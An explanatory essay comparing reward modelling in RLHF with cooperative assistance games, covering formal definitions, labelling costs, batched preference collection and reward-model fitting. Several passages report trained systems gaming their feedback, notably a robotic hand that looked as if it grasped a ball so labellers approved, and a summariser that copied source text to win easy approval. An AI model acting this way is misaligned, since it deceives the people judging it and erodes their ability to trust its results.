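# Separate reward modelling and joint assistance policies: why one was practical to build and the other was not

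## Two ways to train an assistant that does not know the goal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system when nobody can write down exactly what it should do. People judge samples of the system's behaviour, a neural network called the reward model learns from these judgements to score behaviour, and further training pushes the system towards behaviour that scores well. Developers of chat assistants widely adopted the method. An assistance game is another way to set up the same problem. It gives a person and an assistant a joint task and a shared measure of success that only the person knows. The assistant has to infer what she wants from what she does, while helping her.

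Both designs start from the fact that people state their goals badly. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) borrow a textbook example in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. They proposed the assistance game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour. A 2026 retrospective, *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, describes the naive plan whose problems CIRL addressed, which was to infer a reward function for human values from a huge record of behaviour such as the internet and then train an AI to maximise it. The argument over whether to separate learning the goal from acting on it is therefore older than chat assistants.

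### The cooking task

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a cooking example small enough to work through by hand. A person and a robot prepare a meal from bread, meat and tomatoes. The person wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or a tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes). At every time step, each of them prepares one unit of one ingredient, or nothing. Both receive a reward of 1 if they end up with the meal she wanted and 0 otherwise. The robot does not know which meal she wants, and she cannot tell it. This rule imitates the difficulty people have in saying exactly what they want.

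If the robot knew the recipe and the person's moves followed a known rule, the robot would face a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states (here, how much of each ingredient is ready), actions, a rule that gives the chance of each next state from the current state and action alone, and a reward. A discount factor can make later reward count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on what the system has observed, and solving the MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

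Because the robot cannot see the recipe, the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The robot maintains a belief state, which gives a probability for each possible recipe, and revises it as evidence comes in. Suppose it starts at 1/2 for each recipe, and the person picks at random among the units her recipe still lacks. (Both assumptions are added to the task for illustration.) Someone who wants a sandwich then picks bread first with probability 2/3, and someone who wants soup does so with probability 1/4. If the robot sees bread first, its belief in a sandwich rises from 1/2 to 8/11, about 73 per cent. If it sees meat first, its belief rises only to 4/7. If it sees tomatoes, it can be certain the person wants soup, since no sandwich contains them.

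A solution to a POMDP is a plan with branches. In an example from Malik and colleagues, the robot first prepares meat. If the person has meanwhile prepared bread, the robot adds a second bread; if she has prepared tomatoes, it adds more tomatoes; if she has also prepared meat, it does nothing. The value of such a plan is the average of its expected rewards under each recipe, weighted by the probability the robot assigns to that recipe.

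### The same dinner by both designs

In the separate pipeline, training begins well before dinner. The robot produces trial plates, most of them bad. A person looks at two finished plates at a time and picks the better one. A model fitted to her choices gives every plate a score, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the robot to produce high-scoring plates reliably. This follows the outline of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which people compared short clips of simulated robots and Atari play. If the person wanted a sandwich when she judged the plates, the robot makes sandwiches, which it can do alone, in three steps, without looking at her.

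If the user wants soup tomorrow, the learned score will still favour sandwiches. Someone must then collect new comparisons, or the designers must make her current wish an input to both the score and the policy. If the comparisons come from a crowd split evenly between soup and sandwiches, the two meals tie, and a robot that always makes one of them satisfies half its diners.

In the assistance game, the robot learns the person's goal from her actions, without any comparison of plates. The robot starts with meat because both recipes need exactly one unit. In the same step, the person puts down one unit of bread if she wants a sandwich or one of tomato if she wants soup. In the second step, the robot updates its belief and adds another unit of the ingredient she chose. This completes the sandwich; if she wants soup, she adds the missing bread during the same step. Either meal is therefore ready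 after two steps. *AssistanceZero* (2025) contrasts assistants, whose actions should complement the user's, with autocomplete tools such as Copilot, which merely predict or replace the user's actions.

The two-step dinner depends on a convention, because the robot interprets the person's first move correctly only if she moves in the way the plan expects. Soup contains bread too, so a person who started her soup with bread would get the wrong meal.

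### The game written out

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by the following parts.

| Part | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | states of the world, visible to both | units of each ingredient ready |
| $A^H$, $A^R$ | the human's and the robot's actions | prepare one unit, or nothing |
| $T$ | probability of the next state, given the state and both actions | the units just prepared join the rest |
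| $\Theta$ | possible reward parameters θ, which only the human observes | sandwich or soup |
| $R$ | one reward function for both players, which depends on θ | 1 for the meal she wanted, otherwise 0 |
| $P_0$ | starting distribution over states and θ, known to both | nothing ready; some chance of each recipe |
| $\gamma$ | discount factor | how much a later dinner is worth |

The human's policy $\pi^H$ maps θ and the history of play to an action. The robot's policy $\pi^R$ has only the history to go on. The pair of policies earns a joint expected return:

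$$V(\pi^H,\pi^R)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big]$$

The expectation is taken over the starting draw of state and θ and over any later randomness. An optimal pair of policies maximises this expectation. Because it averages over everything the person might have wanted, the same robot policy has to serve both the person who wants a sandwich and the person who wants soup.

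$R$ does not directly reward the human for teaching or the robot for learning. Those behaviours appear only because they raise the return of both players. In this definition, the robot's policy also takes no past rewards as input, so the robot cannot observe during play the reward it is trying to maximise. It can use its belief about θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on that belief and the current state.

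*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated variant of the game, in which the human acts on a private preference each round and the assistant responds to the action it has just seen. In the formal model, the assistant also observes each round's reward, but without θ it cannot work out what a different action would have earned.

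### Where the learning sits

The 2020 paper *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* clearly distinguishes the two approaches, and its first author, Rohin Shah, explained the difference on the podcast TalkRL in 2022. A reward-learning system has one module that infers what people want and another that acts on the result. The first module may produce a full probability distribution over reward functions, so the system can keep the modules separate without committing to a single reward function. An assistance system performs both functions in a single policy, which can act to learn about the reward parameter θ when doing so improves its later actions.

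In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who cannot be reached at the office. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies have the same crust, so the robot should make the crust, wait for Alice, ask her which filling she wants, and add it. A reward-learning system cannot express that plan, because it asks questions in its learning module and bakes in a separate acting module. An integrated policy can also avoid irrelevant questions. A household robot whose only job was to learn θ might ask where Alice would like to hide if Martians landed, since the answer is part of her preferences. A policy that also plans its own future actions can skip that question because the answer is unlikely to affect them. An integrated policy can also learn from Alice's ordinary behavior within a single task, for example by fetching the mixing bowl when she gathers ingredients. The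 cooking task isolates this last ability.

Reward learning is equivalent to a restricted assistance game in which all communication happens in an opening phase and all of the robot's other actions happen in a later one. In Shah's account, alternating between the learning and acting modules, say ten steps of each, does not recover the benefits of assistance, because neither module takes the other into account when planning. The three processes in Christiano and colleagues' pipeline (acting, comparing, fitting) run at the same time, but they remain separate because so little passes between them: clips go to the people, comparisons to the reward model, and the model's parameters to the reinforcement learner.

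Shah said on TalkRL that this distinction concerns what a system does in use, and that human feedback can train a system that then behaves like an assistance policy. For example, a chat model might learn to ask clarifying questions because raters liked replies that asked them. The paper also compares optimal agents without addressing how to obtain one, so it gives a reason to want integrated behaviour but leaves open whether producing it requires integrated training.

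### Three targets that share a name

"Solving" an assistance game can mean finding the optimal pair of policies, finding the best response to a fixed human, or training a network to approximate that best response. Writers often don't distinguish between these, and the kitchen example shows how much this can obscure. Suppose the human and the assistant have only two time steps and any surplus unit spoils the meal.

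The optimal pair succeeds every time by using the convention already described. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe such a pair as the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ. They add that a real system would also have to cope with coordination problems and strategic uncertainty. The optimal pair still serves as a yardstick. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues define "assistance regret" as the gap between what the players earn and what the best joint policies would have earned in hindsight.

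**A best response** is the robot's best policy when the human's policy is fixed. If her choices depend only on her recipe and what is already prepared, she becomes part of the robot's environment and the game reduces to a POMDP. If she picks at random among the units she lacks, and the recipes are equally likely, the robot does best to start with bread, then add meat or more tomatoes if tomatoes have appeared and do nothing otherwise. This succeeds 5 times in 8. No robot policy can do better with her, because she never signals her recipe on purpose.

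When she is paired with the robot from the optimal pair, success falls to 1 in 8. If she wants a sandwich and starts with bread, the robot adds the second piece, as agreed with its original partner, but she has no such agreement and adds one too. A robot policy that is optimal with one partner can therefore do far worse than a cruder policy with another, and a proof that the pair is optimal does not rule this out.

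The human's best behaviour also depends on how the robot learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that standard inverse reinforcement learning is a best response to a person who demonstrates expertly, as if no robot existed, but that such demonstrations are generally not the best way to teach. In their example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either ninety of one kind or fifty of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers all values of θ equally likely. If the human makes two paperclips, as an expert would, the robot infers that she strongly prefers paperclips and makes ninety, for a total value of 47.84. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot makes fifty of each and the total rises to 51.

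Malik and colleagues take a middle position. They allow the human to be imperfectly rational, but require her choices to depend on the value of each action given what the robot will do next. In one such model, she is exponentially more likely to choose an action the higher its value, so she takes the robot's plan into account but can still make mistakes.

Experimenters usually have to work with a learned approximation of the optimal policy. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies a robot that helps a person who is still learning which of several options gives the most reward. Its experiments train a separate recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, for each assumed human policy. They use PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a general-purpose algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. Each run took 100 iterations of 250,000 time steps, or 25 million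 steps per human policy. In a case where the optimal policy was available for comparison, the network chose almost the same actions but earned somewhat less reward, which the paper attributes to approximate optimisation.

When a trained assistant performs poorly, the model of the human may be wrong, the optimiser may have stopped before finding a good policy, or the designers may have optimised the assistant for a kind of partner who does not exist. These faults need different fixes, and a low score alone is not enough to distinguish them.

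### A game in which the human may only compare

Christiano and colleagues remark that their method can count as a specific instance of CIRL in which the human may interact only by stating preferences. The comparison is fair up to a point, because in both designs the human has a goal, the machine lacks access to it, and the machine succeeds to the extent that it serves the human.

In the kitchen example, the restriction means that the human can no longer put down bread or tomatoes. She can only say that the left plate is better, that the right one is better, that they are equally good, or that she cannot compare them. Her answers do not change what is on the counter, so the robot has no work of hers to build on, and it cannot learn her goal by watching her cook. She also loses most of her ability to teach the robot. She could in principle choose her answers for their effect on the learner,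 but the fitting procedure treats each answer as a noisy report of which option she values more.

The robot is also limited because its policy cannot choose to ask questions. A separate rule selects which pairs to show the human, favouring those on which several reward models disagree most. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation and found that it made performance worse on some tasks. They would have preferred to choose each query by the expected value of its information, which is closer to how an assistance policy would decide whether to ask.

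The restriction also removes the partner whose behaviour depends on the robot's plans, which is what made the problem a game. The fitted function then supplies the rewards, leaving what "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" calls "a traditional reinforcement learning problem". Any algorithm can be applied to it if it suits the domain and can tolerate a reward function that changes as new comparisons arrive.

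## Collecting preferences as a separate labelling job

When the human may only compare outputs, her part in training is reduced to a labelling task, in which she picks the best of several. A program can store her answers, and she doesn't need to be present for any later step. The system that Christiano and colleagues built in 2017 shows the whole arrangement on a small scale, and they published enough detail, including the contractors' instructions, to work out what it cost.

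### From a clip to a stored answer

The policy acts and trains while a person compares clips of its behaviour and the program fits three reward models to the stored answers. The program draws about ten times as many pairs of clips as it will show her and keeps those on which the reward models disagree most. Each model learns from a different random resample of the answers. The clips last one to two seconds, and the two in a pair usually start from different situations because the method does not assume that anyone can reset the simulation to a chosen state.

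The contractor watches both clips and answers with the arrow keys. A short guide tells her what counts as good. For a simulated robot called Hopper, the better clip is the one where the robot's centre moves further to the right, and height breaks ties. Before judging an Atari game, she has to play it for five minutes. She should judge only what happens in the clip and ignore how the player got into that position.

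Each stored record holds the two clips and a pair of weights, with no field for the labeller's reasons. A clear preference puts all the weight on the chosen clip, and a tie splits it equally. The program discards pairs that the labeller could not compare.

The contractor is also applying someone else's goal. In an assistance game, only the human knows θ. Here the researchers knew that Hopper should travel to the right and wrote this down for the contractor, who applied it in several hundred comparisons. That made sense for an experiment, since the researchers could then check the trained robot against the task's true score. But it means that even in this first system, the labeller and the person whose goal the robot was meant to learn were different people.

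### What the answers cost

Contractors took an average of three to five seconds to judge each pair. Each simulated robot task needed 700 answers, or 35 to 58 minutes of work. Each Atari game needed 5,500, which would take 4.6 to 7.6 hours at the same speeds. Christiano and colleagues report a total of 30 minutes to 5 hours per task, so the Atari answers probably took close to three seconds each.

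These answers covered under 1 per cent of the policy's experience. In the Atari experiments, each clip lasted 25 time steps, so 5,500 pairs of clips covered 275,000 steps, or about 0.55 per cent of the 50 million steps of training.

Now suppose there were no reward model and a person had to supply the reward at every step. An Atari run took about a day, so to keep up she would have to give almost 580 rewards a second. If the program waited for her instead, and she needed three seconds each time, the run would take nearly 42,000 hours, or about twenty years of full-time work. Showing her less each time would not help much, because raters needed a while just to understand the situation even in a very short clip. (A policy that has to practise alongside a person runs into the same arithmetic, which is one reason for training it with simulated people.)

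Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run with a reward model cost about $25 in computation and about $36 in labelling at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would save little. The estimate holds for tasks that a novice can judge at a glance, and text takes much longer to judge.

### Live, batched or all at once

A laboratory can collect labels while the policy trains, so that people always judge its current behaviour. It can also collect all the labels beforehand, on outputs from the untrained or original policy, or alternate between training and collecting a new batch.

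Christiano and colleagues collected labels during training, but not at a steady rate. A quarter of the labels for the robot tasks came from a policy that acted at random, and the rate of labelling then fell, reaching half its initial level after two million frames. To see whether the later labels mattered, they tested a version that gathered every label at the start, with a program answering in place of people, and it performed badly. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the trained player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies repeated endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, because the policy later visited situations that the early clips did not cover. They concluded that human feedback generally has to be interleaved with training.

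That test is a hard case for collecting everything at once, because a labeller watching a policy act at random sees very little of what a competent one will do. A language model starts much closer to the behaviour its developers want, because it has already learned to write by predicting the next word in a large body of text. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, compared the two approaches on one such model, GPT-2. The tasks were to continue a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Labellers chose the best of four outputs, so each reading of the source text yielded more information.

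Their live system tied the number of labels to the progress of training. Before training episode $n$ could begin, the system had to hold at least

$$l(n)=N_0+(N-N_0)\left(1-\left(1-\frac{n}{N_\pi}\right)^2\right)$$

labels, where $N_0$ is the number collected before training, $N$ the final number and $N_\pi$ the planned number of episodes, two million. Halfway through training, three-quarters of the remaining labels had to be in. If they were late, training paused. The system kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for the labellers at all times and refitted the reward model 19 times along the way.

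Collecting labels during training brought no gain on the style tasks, where judges preferred the live-trained and pre-labelled models about equally often with 5,000 labels each. It did seem to help for summaries, where the live-trained model won on 64 per cent of Reddit posts (the paper's introduction gives 71 per cent) and 65 per cent of news articles with 60,000 labels each. These figures are noisy, and repeating whole runs with human labellers was expensive. In the same comparisons, the Reddit model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40 per cent of the time.

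Ziegler and colleagues nevertheless decided against collecting labels live. Their first reason was the complexity of the software. Label collection, reward model training and policy training all ran as one distributed system, and a bug in any part broke the whole system. The machine learning was also hard to debug because they couldn't change one component while holding the others fixed. They often had to switch to a standalone run to find a fault and then switch back.

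The third reason was label quality. Scale AI, which supplied the labellers, tested them by mixing in questions on which several trusted labellers had already agreed. Those questions used text from the original model. As the policy changed during training, its outputs stopped resembling that text, so a labeller could in principle tell which questions were tests. By the time the tests exposed a poor labeller, the reward model might already have been trained on some of her answers.

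The live-trained model largely learned to copy, taking 71 per cent of its sentences on Reddit and 98 per cent on news whole from the source. Labellers preferred its Reddit summaries to the human-written ones 96 per cent of the time. Ziegler and colleagues did not consider this a success, because copying is easy to check and a labeller who mainly checks for it can work fast. They blamed the live setting for their failure to notice the problem. According to the paper's appendix, an author and a labeller picked the same Reddit summary 38 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for two authors and 25 per cent for chance.

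The proposed middle ground was to collect a batch, fit the reward model, freeze it, train the policy against it, and only then sample the new policy for the next batch. Labellers could take far longer over each batch, and engineers could work on one component at a time. On this evidence, the gain from live labels was modest and depended on the task. The extra trouble of collecting them might have been worth it if the gain had been large and certain.

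### How batches became routine

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), a largely overlapping group at OpenAI, carried out the plan in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They sent labellers large batches of Reddit summaries and retrained their models on all the data collected so far. The summaries came from the current policy, earlier policies, the original posters and various baselines. The team chose this mix by what seemed best at the time, not systematically. They trained the first reward model on 10,790 comparisons and the second on those plus newer ones.

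They called this "offline" collection, the word Ziegler and colleagues had used for labelling only the original model's outputs. Two years later a group at Anthropic called a weekly version of much the same cycle "online". These labels are therefore a poor guide to how fresh the data were, and it is safer to check which model produced the outputs and when.

Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons in batches, which took thousands of labeller hours. Even at two thousand hours, each comparison would have taken almost two minutes on average, whereas labellers could judge a robot clip in a few seconds.

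OpenAI's InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to general requests. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt (the text that a user submits). Ranking four replies gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. With 33,000 prompts, the reward model's data held between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, many of them closely related. The cycle of collecting comparisons and retraining could repeat indefinitely, but most comparisons used replies from models trained to imitate written examples, before any reinforcement learning, so InstructGPT came close to collecting its comparisons all at once.

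Anthropic's labellers judged replies in the middle of a conversation. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an interface in which a crowdworker writes a message, sees two replies, picks one and continues the conversation, which yields about four comparisons per conversation. The first tranche of data held 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. An early reward model preselected the replies for the second tranche, which added 54,000 comparisons. The last 22,000 came from models that the group retrained and redeployed roughly every week for about five weeks.

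By 2023, companies were routinely collecting comparisons in weekly batches. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, lists 1,418,091 comparisons that Meta collected. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between replies from two different model variants and marked how much better the chosen one was. Meta had also paid people to write example answers, but it stopped after 27,540 and moved effort to comparisons because the model's answers were often as good as the human-written ones.

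| Source | Judgements | When people gave them |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per Atari game | throughout training |
| Ziegler and colleagues | 5,000 to 60,000 four-way choices | throughout training, or all before it |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 comparisons | in large batches |
| Ouyang and colleagues | rankings for 33,000 prompts | mostly before reinforcement learning |
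| Bai and colleagues | about 162,000 comparisons | in three tranches, the last updated roughly weekly |
| *Llama 2* | 1,418,091 comparisons | in weekly batches |

Meta followed the same pattern with its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, with new annotations in each. Annotators could now also edit the reply they had chosen, so some records contained three ranked replies.

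Current practice is harder to establish. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still treats comparisons as central to the method. Its two main difficulties would have been familiar in 2019. Comparisons are costly and complex to collect, and they must be collected on outputs of the model being trained. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, finds that Anthropic mentioned adding non-English feedback for Claude 2 in 2023 but did not disclose the scale of that or any later work. Most public label counts therefore date from 2023 or earlier and may not describe the assistants of 2026.

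### What a finished batch allows

Collecting comparisons in batches gave researchers time to manage their labellers. Stiennon and colleagues put new labellers through paid training and kept only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. Between 10 and 20 per cent of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare labellers and discuss their disagreements. In most batches, the researchers also repeated a standard comparison between an early model's summaries and the human-written ones to check whether the labellers' standards were drifting. The win rate stayed roughly constant.

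On one subset of this data, labellers agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, slightly more than researchers agreed with each other. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 38 per cent agreement on the four-way choices of 2019, where chance would give 25 per cent, but it is a much better result. Careful management probably contributed more to it than batching itself. Still, the researchers could hardly have done most of that management work if a training run had been on hold until the next thousand answers arrived.

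Labellers can also work in parallel with each other and with the engineers. Forty contractors ranking replies don't need to share a schedule or respond to one another's answers. Bai and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the first two tranches of data while crowdworkers were still producing the third.

Comparisons can also be reused, because a judgement that one reply is better than another still applies to those two replies, whichever model later learns from it. Records from an assistance game are harder to reuse, because what a person did next depended on what that particular assistant had just done. For Llama 2, Meta first trained its reward models on about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets, including some from Anthropic and OpenAI, while it began collecting its own. It saw no harm from the public data and kept them in. For Llama 3, Meta trained the reward model on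 all the comparisons available at the time, but used only the latest batches for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

A research group can skip the labelling job by using existing preference data. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes data gathered independently of the model's training as generally easier to obtain, largely because so much is already public. Some of it contains no new human judgement, and one dataset in the survey consists of roughly a million preferences generated by AI models.

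### Old labels and substitute users

Stored comparisons cover outputs from earlier policies and may not represent what the policy produces after further training. According to *Llama 2*, a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly on outputs from a newer model, so Meta gathered fresh comparisons from the latest model before each new round of tuning. Meta also held back 1,000 examples from every batch as a test set.

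The clearest evidence that newer data help comes from a controlled test by Bai and colleagues, who trained one assistant on about 44,000 comparisons from the first tranche and another on an equal-sized mixture, with about 15,000 from each of the three tranches. Settings were otherwise identical, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant. The group notes that part of the advantage may have come from the labellers, whose quality had probably improved over the project. Older labels can still be useful, as InstructGPT shows. Its comparisons came mostly from earlier models, yet labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter version's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85 per cent of the time. Labels presumably go out of date faster when training moves the policy further, and developers usually penalise large moves.

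Nobody seems to have found the best way to interleave training with interaction. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two rounds of collecting feedback, updating the reward model and retraining for agents that build towers in a simulated world, but leaves that question open.

The other problem is that the labeller stands in for the user, and more frequent batches would not fix that. An InstructGPT contractor usually judged replies to a prompt that a customer had submitted, and had to guess from the text what the customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the guess could be wrong. They describe the model as aligned with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. New labellers who had contributed no training data liked the model about as much as the original forty did,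 so the result did not depend on the original group's tastes, but the new labellers were also guessing what customers wanted.

In Anthropic's and Meta's set-ups, the labeller wrote the request herself, so she did not have to guess what the user wanted. But she usually invented the request for the job and would not have to live with the answer. Her instructions could also lead her to choose replies that a user would not want. When Anthropic collected its harmlessness data, it asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and then choose the *more* harmful reply, in order to explore bad behaviour thoroughly. Bai and colleagues later regretted this. Beyond the first turn, the data contained no examples of a sophisticated answer to a harmful request, and the models learned what to avoid but not what to do instead.

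OpenAI instructed its contractors to infer what the user intended when a prompt was confusing, and to skip the task if it was very unclear. An assistant could have asked the user what she meant, but the contractors labelled prompts separately, when the user was no longer there to answer.

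## Fitting a reward model and using it more than once

A stored comparison shows which of two outputs a labeller preferred. Training a policy requires a score for any output the policy might produce, and people will never judge most of those. The reward model provides the missing scores. Fitting it is probably the easiest step in the pipeline, and a laboratory can then use it for several purposes. Separating the stages also starts to cause problems at this step, because the scores are most reliable for outputs that resemble the ones people judged.

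### From a choice to a score

The usual method goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Suppose every output has a positive strength $w$, and a person choosing between two outputs picks each with a probability equal to its share of their combined strength, so that the first wins with probability $w_1/(w_1+w_2)$. A neural network can output any number, positive or negative, so let the network produce a score $r$ and set $w=e^{r}$. The probability that the person prefers output 1 is then

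$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 2.0 and 1.0 give a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, and so do scores of 7.0 and 6.0. A difference of 2 gives about 0.88. Since the zero point is arbitrary, developers set it afterwards. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labellers' own example answers averaged zero.

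Fitting the model means choosing the network's parameters so that the recorded answers become as probable as possible. If the answers are independent, their joint probability is a product. Taking the logarithm and reversing the sign turns this product into a sum to minimise, known as the cross-entropy loss:

$$L=-\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the reply the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the other one. The pair with scores of 2.0 and 1.0 adds 0.31 to the loss if the labeller chose the first reply and 1.31 if she chose the second. In the second case, the correction to the score gap is about 2.7 times as strong. If 100 labellers judged the same pair and 73 chose the first reply, the loss would be lowest at a gap of almost exactly 1.

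In the 2017 experiments, the reward model scored single moments of play, so Christiano and colleagues added up the scores over each of the two clips being compared and put the totals into the same formula. When a comparison was marked as a tie, training pushed the two totals closer together. The loss in *Llama 2* also uses annotators' ratings of how much better the preferred reply was. It subtracts a margin from the score gap, with a larger margin for clearer preferences, so the model has to separate those pairs further to reach the same loss.

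### An ordinary supervised learning job

Fitting a reward model is supervised learning, like training a network to label photographs. The program reads stored pairs, compares the network's predictions with the recorded answers and adjusts the network. It doesn't need to simulate an environment or run a policy. For text, developers usually start from a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number.

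The difficulties are the familiar ones of supervised learning. Ouyang and colleagues could change the learning rate by up to 50 per cent with little effect, but if they went through the data more than once, the model quickly overfitted, fitting its training examples at the expense of new ones. Their rankings caused a related problem. A reply that a labeller has ranked against eight others appears in eight pairs, and when the team shuffled all the pairs together, the model overfitted in a single pass. They solved this by training on all the pairs from one prompt together, which also saved computation because the network had to process each reply only once. A second pass does not always hurt, however. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many reward models for *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for such models, and eight of the best 18 had gone through the data twice.

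Developers can set some comparisons aside and check how often the fitted model gives the higher score to the output that people chose. Guessing would be right half the time. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6 per cent of those made by the unseen group. The labellers agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, so there was little room for the models to do better.

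Accuracy also depends on how hard the pairs are. Meta's helpfulness model was right on 63 per cent of its own test set overall, but on 81 per cent of the pairs where the annotator had marked one reply as significantly better, and on 55 per cent where she had marked the difference as negligible or was unsure. People also agree less on close pairs, and *Llama 2* argues that accuracy on the clear ones matters most for improving the policy.

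A laboratory can therefore detect a badly fitted reward model before training a policy on it. An assistance policy has no separate score to test unless its designers add one.

### What the fit assumes about people

The formula only has to describe how the labeller chooses between two options on a screen, whereas a joint policy's human model has to predict how she would cook, what she would do next and how she would react to an assistant.

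Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 per cent chance that the labeller answered at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. The predicted probability becomes $0.9P+0.05$, which turns 0.73 into 0.71. The change matters more for large gaps. Under the plain formula, one mistaken answer on a pair with a gap of 10 adds about 10 to the loss and can shift the fitted scores a lot. With the random-answer assumption, no answer can add more than about 3.

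The formula also rests on larger assumptions. A score gap of 1 fits both a hesitant labeller who picks the higher-scoring reply 73 per cent of the time and a group in which 73 per cent of the members always pick that reply and the rest never do. These cases cannot be distinguished from the score alone, although they call for different behaviour from an assistant. Adding up the scores over a clip also assumes that the labeller does not care when in the clip something happens. And the model learns what labellers chose, which may differ from what they wanted. In one of OpenAI's early demonstrations, a robotic hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball without grasping it, and labellers approved. A held-out test cannot catch this error, because the test answers contain it too.

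### One score, several uses

OpenAI trained all three sizes of InstructGPT (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters) with a single 6-billion-parameter reward model. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have predicted the labellers' choices better, but its training was less stable, and using it would have greatly increased the computation that PPO needed. In preliminary experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models led to equally strong policies. So the reward model and the policy can differ in size, and a laboratory can save money by keeping the reward model small.

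A reward model can also improve results without changing the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n replies to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. For Llama 2, Meta also trained the policy on the highest-scoring replies, a method it calls rejection sampling. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, produced the samples, and Meta trained the smaller models on its highest-scoring replies. Meta used this method alone for the first four rounds of reinforcement learning, then added PPO without changing how it collected comparisons.

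The replies that a reward model scores highest can be reused as training data. The third version of the Llama 2 chat model had become worse at writing rhyming poems, so Meta brought the best samples from earlier versions back into the training data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the reward model chose the best of 10 to 30 replies to each prompt, and that these became part of the data for supervised fine-tuning.

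Laboratories also use reward models to choose between versions of a policy. Ouyang and colleagues selected their supervised models by reward-model score, which predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. They also used the score to choose a baseline. Two of them spent an hour each looking for an introductory text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions without fine-tuning, and the baseline was GPT-3 with the highest-scoring text. Meta compared candidate models by reward score in each round and paid for human evaluation only of the major versions.

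Designers can combine two reward models. Meta fitted one for helpfulness and one for safety, because it is difficult to train a single model to judge both. During PPO, Meta used the safety score if the prompt had a warning tag or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Designers can change such a rule without collecting new annotations. *GRAM* (2025), a paper on general-purpose reward models, reuses a fitted model by training it a little further on comparisons from a new task.

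None of these uses requires another human answer for scoring. But if the same score is used to train the policy and then to evaluate it, a flaw in the score will go unnoticed. To guard against this, Meta compared the scores with ratings from three annotators per answer and found them well calibrated overall. It also ran a second reward model, fitted to public data, and saw no sign that the two models' scores were diverging. When GPT-4 replaced Meta's own reward model as the judge, the Llama 2 chat model's lead over ChatGPT shrank, though its latest version still won more than 60 per cent of the time.

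### Does an accurate scorer train a good policy?

*Llama 2* claims that, all else being equal, improving the reward model directly improves the chat model. Researchers have since found that this holds much better for ranking finished replies than for training, so a laboratory can't rely on picking the most accurate reward model from a public list and training any policy with it.

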